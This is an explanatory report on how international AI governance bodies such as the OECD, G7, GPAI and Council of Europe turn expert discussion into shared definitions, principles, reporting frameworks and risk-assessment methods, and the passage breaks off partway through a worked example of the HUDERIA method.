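# How AI governance researchers and intergovernmental bodies turn discussion into shared solutions

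## Who takes part and how talk becomes an agreed result

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, voluntary codes and institutions that societies use to try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence and spread its benefits. Most of it is national, but a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, and a government that restrains its own firms worries about governments that do not. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, describe rapid growth in international AI policymaking from 2018 onward, most of it non-binding principles and guidelines.

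Much of this activity produces little more than a communiqué. A smaller part produces a shared solution, meaning a text, method, test or assessment that bodies in more than one country have adopted and use.

### Research centres, training programmes and intergovernmental bodies

Research centres supply evidence, options and sometimes whole drafts. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, is a think tank that studies how law might govern advanced AI. Its paper *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions, and sets out the objections to each model. Few ministries have staff with the time to do that. But a research centre has no authority to pick one of the proposals, and founding an institution seems much harder than designing one, judging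 by how many proposals there are.

Training programmes supply some of the participants. The Horizon Fellowship in the United States, for example, places specialists in emerging technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such a programme can enable someone who understands AI models to work with the officials writing a rule. It does not control what that person does there, and its effects are slow and hard to trace.

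Intergovernmental bodies, whose members are states, can formally adopt agreements and give them legitimacy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, and a permanent staff, or secretariat, in Paris. All of its members and eight other countries signed its 2019 recommendation on AI, but the recommendation addresses governments, not companies, and is a political commitment without legal force. Golpayegani and colleagues note that 193 countries back UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is also voluntary. The European Union is the main exception because its member states have given it the power to pass regulations that bind companies directly.

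Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text commits them to and how they carry it out, although the many experts and companies now in these meetings can seem to be deciding as well as advising. He draws partly on his own attendance at UN and military-AI meetings. If he is right, researchers exert their influence mostly before the formal decision.

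### Five steps and the evidence for each

A shared solution usually goes through five steps. Participants often claim credit for a later step when they have only completed an earlier one, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would show that each step took place.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | A written mandate: the task that states give a body, including what it may not do | A speech or panel on the topic |
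| Gathering evidence | A published review, dataset or test result, with its methods and contributors | A statement that the organisers "consulted experts" |
| Drafting | Successive drafts, named drafters, comments that changed the wording | Letters of support |
| Adoption | A formal decision by a body to accept the product as its own | A friendly mention in a communiqué |
| Use | A law, company procedure or test that changed because of the product | Downloads, citations, press coverage |

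Failure at the first step is easy to miss because the work that follows may be excellent. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored it.

Maas and Villalobos distinguish institutions that gather evidence from those that reach political agreement. A scientific panel tells governments what research shows and leaves the response to them. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate research. Critics of copying it for AI point out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the IPCC, that restricted access to data hampers research on digital technologies, and that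 scientists agree much less about some AI risks. Political clubs such as the OECD or the G7 can often move faster because their members already think somewhat alike, but their agreements presumably cover fewer countries.

Drafting tends to leave the best written record, which sometimes reflects badly on the process. The human rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD) observed in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) that the G7 published its 2023 guiding principles for companies that build advanced AI three working days after the last deadline for comments. Anyone who claims to have shaped those principles through the consultation should be able to identify a sentence that changed.

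Governments can adopt an agreement to different degrees. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU signed it, but according to Golpayegani and colleagues, none had ratified it as of March 2026, so it was not yet binding.

Use is the hardest step to prove. A reference in a national strategy shows only that somebody read the text. Proving use requires evidence that a government, company or evaluator acted differently, and some reason to think it would not have done so anyway.

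### Two payoff tables

How far a discussion gets depends heavily on what each party could gain by breaking the agreement afterwards. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, distinguishes two situations that can look similar to negotiators. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the party choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the party choosing the column. The numbers are illustrative.

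In the first table, two regulators want AI companies to report safety incidents, and each must choose a reporting format. If the formats match, the regulators can pool their data, and companies fill in one form.

| | Regulator 2: format A | Regulator 2: format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator 1: format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Regulator 1: format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination problem. Regulator 1 gets 2 if it uses the same format as Regulator 2, and nothing otherwise. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither party can do better by changing its own choice alone. The only danger is that they guess differently, and a phone call removes it. When Regulator 1 announces format A, Regulator 2 has good reason to believe it, because a false announcement would leave Regulator 1 with nothing as well. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements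 self-enforcing in the strict sense that a party that deviates is immediately worse off, without anyone having to punish it.

In the second table, two states choose between restraint in developing a dangerous AI capability and pressing ahead for advantage.

| | State 2: restrain | State 2: advance |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1: advance** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a cooperation problem known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Stein calls "collaboration". If State 2 restrains, State 1 gets 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If State 2 advances, State 1 gets 2 by advancing and 1 by restraining. State 1 therefore does better by advancing in either case. The same reasoning applies to State 2, so both advance and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restrained.

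Now suppose the two foreign ministers meet and promise restraint. State 1 gains if State 2 holds back, whatever State 1 itself plans to do. State 2's restraint raises State 1's payoff from 1 to 3 if State 1 keeps its promise, and from 2 to 4 if it breaks it. State 1 would therefore make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it, so State 2 learns nothing from it about State 1's plans. Even if State 2 believed the promise, its best reply would be to advance.

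Economists call communication that does not directly affect payoffs "cheap talk". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain its limits with the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability but whose employer does not. If a less able applicant would be miserable in the demanding job, the employer can simply ask her how able she is. If every applicant wants the demanding job because it pays more, they will all claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. If the applicant is tempted to exaggerate only somewhat, vague statements can still be believable, but they have to be vaguer the further her interests diverge from the employer's. This may partly explain why states with mixed motives sign such imprecise declarations.

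Solving a cooperation problem takes more than talk. Stein proposes mechanisms to detect cheating and secure compliance, because these change the payoffs. For example, if an inspection and a penalty together cut the reward for advancing alone from 4 to 2, restraint would become the best reply to restraint. Stein doubts the standard objection that repeated interaction can produce cooperation between states without a formal agreement, because states fear for their survival and the stakes of being cheated once are very high.

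Real cases are more complicated than either table. Suppose each regulator has already built its systems around its own format, so that a match on A gives payoffs of 3, 2 and a match on B gives 2, 3. Both still want to match, but each wants the other to switch. Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that talk then achieves only partial coordination, even when the conflict is small, and he named the choice of compatibility standards as one application. A respected third party with its own draft could plausibly help.

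Not every arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Snidal criticized scholars for treating that game as the whole problem of international cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, matches capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma, standard-setting to coordination games, and the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to do so.

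*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend mainly on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it would be relatively mild, both race, especially when neither has a clear lead. If they think it would be worse, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone, so the race becomes a problem of trust. If they think it would be worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. It is also possible for the leader to pause while the laggard races.

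The second table subtracts 2, the expected loss from disaster, from every payoff where at least one state advances, which turns the situation into a trust problem. If both states hold back, each still gets 3. A state that advances alone now gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and if both advance, each gets 0. A state now does best to hold back if the other does, though it still does best to advance if the other advances. Talk helps more here than before. It helps less than it does with the reporting formats, because a state that secretly meant to advance would still like the other to hold back.

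Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost is rising, and cite opinion polls and open letters from researchers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the model depends on the perceptions of the governments making the choice.

### Epistemic communities

Both tables take for granted that each party knows its own payoffs. With a new technology it may not, and this is where experts come in. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how governments work out what they want when they do not understand the technical side of a problem. His answer was that they turn to what he called an epistemic community, "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain". Expertise alone does not make one. Its members also share:

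- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise.

Officials who cannot foresee the consequences of their choices ask experts for advice, and the experts' interpretation of the problem shapes what the officials see as their national interest. If members of the expert community go on to hold posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original crisis. The special issue traced such groups in cases including nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer. Haas cautioned that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects whether they follow the experts. One study in the issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights.

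AI probably does not have a single epistemic community in this sense. GPD found that some initiatives used "safety" to mean existential risk from systems that escape human control, while others meant discrimination, surveillance and similar harms that already occur. People who disagree about what "safety" means also disagree about causes, and probably about what a good policy would achieve. There may be several communities, each with its own route to governments.

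### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Decision-makers may ignore experts even when the experts agree. Cash and colleagues studied how scientific advice reaches decision-makers in water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that the advice must meet three conditions.

Salience is relevance to a choice the user faces. A farmer needs to know before planting when the rain will come and how much will fall. Credibility is whether the user thinks the information meets scientific standards. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part and which organisations back the work. Legitimacy is whether the user thinks the process was fair and considered the views and interests of those concerned. The IPCC faced this problem early on, when participants from developing countries questioned how few of their scientists it included.

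Particular audiences judge a report's relevance, credibility and legitimacy, so the same report can be accepted in Washington and rejected in Nairobi. A report needs a minimum of each quality, and extra credibility does not make up for a lack of legitimacy. Strengthening one can also weaken another. Officials who help set the questions make a report more relevant, but they may also make it look political. Scientists who exclude officials protect their own credibility but risk answering a question nobody asked. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that grew out of this research, argues that efforts to link science to action work better when they strengthen all three qualities at once.

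### Many forums and nobody in charge

A finished product also needs a forum to take it up, and AI governance has many. GPD counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI governance in October 2023. Nearly a quarter came from the UN system, and only two, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, aimed at binding rules across borders. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI wrote of "hundreds" of guides, frameworks and principles, but that total included documents from companies as well as governments.

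Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which fell under five separate international regimes, including a trade agreement, a biodiversity convention and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. No rule settled which regime prevailed when they conflicted.

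They expected existing texts to constrain later ones and states to seek out the forum that suits them best. They also expected rules made in different places to contradict each other, and negotiators to hide the contradictions with broad wording, leaving governments to work out the meaning when they apply the rules. The first of these has already happened in AI, where the G20 based its principles on the OECD's. Most AI texts are voluntary, so contradictions between them matter less in court than in daily work. There they reduce interoperability, the degree to which different countries' rules, terms and reports can be used together without being identical.

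The AI summits are the most visible forum in the complex. They are occasional meetings of governments, companies and researchers, each with its own host:

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- **May 2024:** AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris, France
- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India
- **2027 (planned):** Geneva, Switzerland

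The summit names show that hosts have changed the focus from safety to action to impact. Because hosts are free to do this, a summit is a good place to launch a test method or report, but maintaining one generally requires a standing body.

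## The OECD: principles, a shared definition and company reporting

The OECD is such a body, with committees that continue to meet after ministerial meetings end. It held its first forum on AI in 2016. In May 2019 its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, covering matters such as human rights, transparency and safety. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and retraining workers.

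### From an expert group to the G20

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where officials from member governments sit, agreed to form an expert group to work out principles for AI. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019: twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and once in Dubai.

The OECD's list of participants names 55 members. Thirty-one represented 23 countries, and two came from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society two each, and the engineers' association IEEE one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from MIT and Harvard. Some countries also gave their seats to academics, including Japan, which sent two professors, and New Zealand, which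 sent a university lecturer. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they were not OECD members, but China had no representative.

The expert group's chair, Wonki Min, was a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry. He also chaired the committee that commissioned the group and received its paper. Having the same chair for both probably helped the draft move quickly.

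Government delegates in the committee, not the experts, drafted the Recommendation from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, about a year after the committee had decided to form the group. The signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

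Governments kept the experts' outline. In conference slides titled *The OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, Wyckoff (2019) summarised the group's output as five principles, four policy recommendations and one recommendation on international cooperation. The final text has the same structure. The OECD credits the group's paper with providing a common understanding of what an AI system is and of the stages of its life cycle. Delegates presumably added the legal clauses that invite other countries to join and instruct the committee to report back within five years. The OECD's history of the drafting does not identify which sentences the delegates rewrote, so it is uncertain how much of the final wording is the experts'.

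At the G20 summit in Osaka that June, five weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, leaders welcomed "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. This extended the principles to China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had been in the expert group. These five countries committed to less than the countries that adhered to the OECD principles, because their leaders welcomed the text without signing up to it.

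Both versions of the Principles are public, so the changes governments made later are easier to see. Ministers revised them in May 2024, mainly in response to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The current OECD text calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It also covers deliberate misuse and the spread of false information, which the 2019 version did not mention. On transparency, it now calls for plain information about the sources of a system's data, but only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that is also new.

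### Evidence that governments use the Principles

The OECD (2024) assessed the first five years of its AI Recommendation in a report to its ministers. By January 2024, its database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Forty-one of the 46 countries that had signed the Recommendation had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries had one in 2017.

These counts are weak evidence of influence. Governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies in those years, and a principle as broad as "inclusive growth" will match almost any strategy. The OECD was also assessing its own principles, partly through a questionnaire to the governments that had adopted them.

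The report gives several examples of explicit borrowing, which is better evidence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies integrate or draw on the Principles. The US standards agency, NIST, used an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Even in these cases, it is hard to know what the governments would have written without the OECD.

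The OECD's continuing work on its AI principles deserves some of the credit for whatever use they have had. In February 2020 it launched an online observatory of national AI policies and a standing network of experts, and in 2022 it set up a working party on AI. Twice a year, staff ask a contact point in each participating jurisdiction what has changed.

### One definition in three texts

The strongest evidence of use is for the OECD's one-sentence definition of an AI system. Every AI law needs such a definition because it determines who has to follow the law. If each legislature writes its own, the same program could be a regulated AI system in one country and ordinary software in another. Most governments probably care more about having a matching definition than about its exact wording, so this problem resembles the reporting-format problem in the first section.

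By 2023 the OECD's 2019 definition fitted the technology badly. It described a system that works towards "human-defined objectives" and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot mainly produces text, and its developers do not write down all its objectives. It learns some by imitating human writing and others from people's ratings of its answers. The OECD used ChatGPT to explain why the new definition refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives. Its other example was a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules but with no explicit goal of protecting lives.

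The revision also introduced the verb "infers". A system infers how to generate an output when it computes a result by passing an input through a model. For instance, an image classifier runs the pixels of a photograph through a neural network and produces a label for the object shown. The word "content" made it clear that the Principles cover generative AI, although the OECD considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.

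Member countries agreed to update the definition urgently, before the OECD finished the five-year review it was already preparing. The OECD wrote that it hoped to "foster broad alignment" with rules under negotiation in the EU and Japan. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, before the fifth round of EU negotiations on the AI Act, which was due on 6 December.

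The European Parliament had already taken a position in June. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) sets the Parliament's wording beside the old and new OECD versions. The table below adds the final EU definition, from Article 3 of the AI Act, and the definition in the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024).

| | OECD, 2019 | European Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe treaty, 2024 |
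|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| **What the system does** | "make" | "generate outputs" | "infers… how to generate outputs" | "infers… how to generate outputs" | "infers… how to generate outputs" |
| **Mentions "content"** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
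| **Surroundings** | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| **Autonomy** | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" |
| **Adaptiveness after deployment** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | systems "vary in their levels" | "may exhibit adaptiveness" | systems "vary in their levels" |

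The Council of Europe copied the OECD's definition almost word for word. The only substantive difference is that outputs "may" influence their surroundings, where the OECD has "can". In the explanatory report to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) wrote that its drafters chose the text because of the quality of the OECD's work and because shared terminology would make it easier to apply different agreements together. The choice was also easy to negotiate because nine of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the talks, including the United States and Japan, had already signed the OECD Recommendation.

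Influence between the OECD and the EU was less one-sided than the OECD's account suggests. The Parliament used "explicit or implicit" and "physical" five months before the OECD did. The OECD may have followed the Parliament, or both may have drawn on the same conversations, since the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work. The OECD said it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align with "other international processes". But "infers", "content" and "adaptiveness" were missing from the Parliament's version. They appeared in the OECD's revision of November 2023 and then in the final Act, so the EU very probably took them from the OECD. Recital 12 of the Act gives the reason: the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations.

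The Act also kept a phrase that the OECD had just dropped, "designed to operate with varying levels" of autonomy. The OECD removed it because a reader might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU moved it from a separate sentence into the definition proper, which has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some degree of autonomy as a necessary condition, so a system that works only under full manual control is not an AI system in EU law. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says "may". In the OECD's version, autonomy and adaptiveness appear in a second sentence about how systems differ, and neither looks like a requirement.

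Regulators can still interpret a shared definition differently. The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that infer only "in a narrow manner", such as those that speed up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation. Countries that join the Council of Europe treaty may specify the definition further in their own law, provided they do not narrow it. So a regulator outside the EU could read nearly the same sentence and include software that the Commission leaves out. The OECD has some influence on these interpretations through the explanatory memorandum it published with the new definition. The Commission cites it when distinguishing between building a system and using it, and the treaty's drafters also took note of it.

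The OECD now lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition. The US listing can't cover every level of government. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, that executive orders on AI in about 13 states do not define AI consistently.

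Faveri and colleagues also point out that when a body copies existing rules, it makes the overall set of rules simpler but entrenches the copied ones further. The OECD can change its definition in a few weeks once its members agree, whereas the EU has to amend a regulation and the Council of Europe a treaty. If the 2023 wording fits some future kind of AI as badly as the 2019 wording fitted chatbots, the OECD could fix its version quickly, but the three texts would then no longer match.

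### The Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's other large effort in these years, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), went less well. Canada and France first proposed it in December 2018 as an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. By the time it started work in June 2020, it had become a group of 14 countries and the EU that aimed to turn principles into practical projects. Members had to share a commitment to the Recommendation. The OECD (2022) counts the launch among the cooperative achievements that followed its Principles.

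GPAI had an elaborate structure for its size. Its secretariat was at the OECD in Paris. Experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris provided the groups with staff and managed their projects, and a third centre opened later in Tokyo.

The groups produced reports, workshops and pilot projects. One report, for the 2021 UN climate conference, gave governments recommendations on using AI to cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. A 2023 paper proposed that companies should release a powerful generative model only if they also supply a reliable tool for detecting its output. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The paper may have influenced that requirement, but many people were calling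 for watermarks by then, and it is hard to show that the Act would have been different without GPAI.

It is difficult to name another law or government procedure that changed because of GPAI's work, plausibly because of how that work reached governments. The 2018 expert group wrote for one committee, which had requested the paper and wanted to adopt something by a set date. GPAI's experts published under their own names, noting that their views were not necessarily those of the member governments, and no ministry had to respond to their reports. Of the five steps described in the first section, GPAI carried out evidence gathering and drafting but had no regular route to adoption.

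GPAI also had a competitor in the same building, the OECD, which had launched its own network of AI experts four months before GPAI began. Many governments belonged to both GPAI and the OECD. A busy official with a question about AI policy could take it to the OECD, whose committees they probably already attended.

At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI's members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The merged partnership kept the name GPAI and started with 44 members. Countries outside the OECD, such as India, have the same standing in it as OECD members, which they do not have in the OECD's ordinary committees. This was presumably much of the attraction for India. The OECD can now claim to speak for more than rich democracies, although China is still not a member of GPAI.

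In 2026 the partnership works largely as a programme of the OECD. The OECD's current tasks include analysing AI agents, studying AI in agriculture, and calling for open-source additions to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It is also writing an AI policy toolkit with countries outside GPAI. The toolkit was on the agenda when OECD ministers met in June 2026, so it has reached people who can adopt it. It is too early to tell whether ministries will change anything because of it.

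The Montreal centre still describes its role as supporting GPAI. In November 2025 it published the interoperability report by Faveri and colleagues, with money from Google's philanthropic arm. A research centre whose original arrangement has ended may have to take funding from whatever sources are available, and governments may reasonably ask who paid for its advice.

### The Hiroshima code and the company reports

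The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency, is aimed at companies rather than governments. That October, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions include assessing risks before release, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft.

The G7 has no secretariat, and its presidency moves to another country every January, so the code could easily have lapsed when Japan's presidency ended. Italy, which took over in 2024, made implementing the code a priority. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), a summary from the Italian presidency, G7 members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code.

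The OECD responded with a questionnaire, which its staff designed with experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Organisations tested a draft in mid-2024, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, and the final version came out on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the Paris summit. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects it covers, including how an organisation identifies risks, secures its information, labels AI-generated content and funds safety research. The OECD publishes each set of answers in full under the organisation's name and invites annual updates.

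Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 are Japanese, which suggests that the Japanese government's backing mattered a good deal. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers are not on the list.

Nineteen organisations had reported by the first publication in April 2025, which the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* called the mechanism's first tangible outcome. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That is a small number worldwide, but the reports cover several of the companies that train the most capable models.

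The OECD published its analysis of the answers in September 2025. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reports the main finding that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. Large technology firms tended to describe more advanced practices than the rest, and few other respondents used watermarks or similar tools to show where content came from. The respondents also included telecoms companies, consultancies and universities. Some of the difference probably reflects what each organisation does, since a university, for example, has less need of a watermark than a company that sells an image generator.

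These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves. Participation is voluntary and nobody checks the answers, so a careless developer can stay away or submit a well-written description of procedures that its engineers ignore. CADE notes that being on the OECD's list of participants is not an endorsement or certification, and the OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

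Defenders reply that publication partly substitutes for inspection, because anyone can compare two companies' answers and the companies know it. Reporting may also improve a company's internal practices, since someone has to find out what the procedures are before describing them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* relays feedback from participants, who reported several internal benefits. This evidence is somewhat weakened because the participants chose to take part and their feedback was relayed by the government that began the process.

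A reply is more useful when its answers are specific. Any developer will write that it "takes safety seriously", which is cheap talk in the sense of the first section. But if a developer states that outside testers examine every major model before release, a tester, a former employee or a journalist could show the statement to be false, and in some countries a false claim of this kind might bring legal trouble. The questionnaire is therefore most useful where developers answer with claims that an outsider could refute. It would be more useful still if somebody regularly checked a few of those claims.

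The OECD has so far focused on getting more reports. In March 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) announced that staff were simplifying the questionnaire and invited organisations to pilot a second version. The OECD (2026) launched that version at its ministerial meeting on 2 June and set 1 September as the deadline for inclusion in the next analysis. This version is open to organisations that use or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, told IT-Online that the simpler process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms.

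Twenty-five reports are too few to establish a norm, and a long questionnaire deters firms without a compliance department, so there is a case for shortening it. But the developers who could do the most damage are few and large, and they have the resources to answer hard questions. A hundred short reports from firms that use other companies' models would make the framework look much more successful without revealing much more about those developers.

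The framework would also attract more reports if completing the questionnaire saved companies work elsewhere. The OECD hopes to align it with several other risk management systems, but a company that completes it must still file whatever documents the EU or any other regulator requires. If a regulator agreed to accept some of the same answers, companies would have less to file, and the regulator would have a reason to check what they wrote.

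## Researchers as drafters: the Council of Europe's risk method and the EU's code of practice

The OECD's expert group wrote a paper, and government delegates turned it into the Recommendation. Two later European projects left more of the writing to researchers. The Council of Europe asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to design a method for assessing how an AI system might affect people's rights. The method has no legal effect. The European Commission gave researchers an even larger role, appointing 13 independent experts to write a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The code has become the standard way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

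### The Turing Institute's proposal

The Council of Europe began preparing its treaty on AI in 2019, when it asked CAHAI, a temporary committee of government representatives, whether one was feasible, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The Turing Institute first supplied a primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), which explained how machine learning works, which laws already applied to it and what a new legal framework might contain. The committee's policy group, which had outlined an impact assessment for AI systems, then asked the institute for a version that people could use.

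The institute delivered its proposal in September 2021. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, took more than 320 pages, and apologised to readers in advance for the length. The framework had four parts:

- a preliminary risk analysis;
- a process for involving the people affected;
- a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, or HUDERIA;
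- an "assurance case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets goals such as safety and fairness.

The institute's proposal included a formula for deciding which systems need close scrutiny. That formula is a policy choice, however technical it looks, so the institute was too modest when it said it wanted to give the committee a framework for its policy decisions rather than propose policies of its own.

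### Assessing a hiring system

Suppose a public employment agency wants an AI system that ranks job applicants, and expects to use it on 60,000 people. Under the 2021 proposal, the project team would first describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects, then answer about 70 questions on risk factors. Some answers would halt the project, for example if the team could not establish a legal basis for the system. Others would identify risks for the team to examine closely, such as discrimination, since the applicants include vulnerable groups.

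Next come forty prompts about possible harms. The team estimates how likely each one is, and the form calculates a score:

**Risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

Gravity runs from 1 (moderate or minor) to 4 (catastrophic), and likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected scores 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

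A sample report in the proposal gives discrimination a gravity of 3. If the agency's team thinks discrimination is "likely", the hiring system scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is high, and the proposal recommends full risk management and extensive involvement of the people affected. If someone persuades the team that discrimination is only "possible", the score falls to 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is moderate, and the agency may be able to take narrower measures. The score therefore depends heavily on a guess by people who presumably want to build the system.

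Risk analysts usually multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues added the scores because their categories are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Each tenfold increase in the number of people affected adds half a point, while each step in gravity adds a full point, so one step in gravity counts as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of people affected. People would disagree about whether that weighting is acceptable, but few officials filling in the form would notice that they were applying it.

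One of the proposal's examples also contradicts its formula. The proposal rates a "serious" harm that is likely to occur in a system affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The institute did warn the committee that this part of the framework was unexplored territory and asked reviewers to check it closely.

In November 2024, states adopted a different version, set out in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). HUDERIA now refers to the whole method, which also has four parts. The agency could work through them as follows.

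1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team looks for risk factors in how the agency will apply the system, how developers built it and how staff will use it. Here these might include a history of bias in recruitment, training data taken from past hiring decisions, and recruiters who rarely overrule a ranking. For each possible harm, the team considers how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how probable it is. It also asks whether the agency needs AI for this task at all. A low-risk system needs no further assessment.
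2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies who could lose out, such as older or disabled applicants, and considers what its own members are likely to miss. It then chooses a way to consult them, such as interviews with people whom the agency turned down before.
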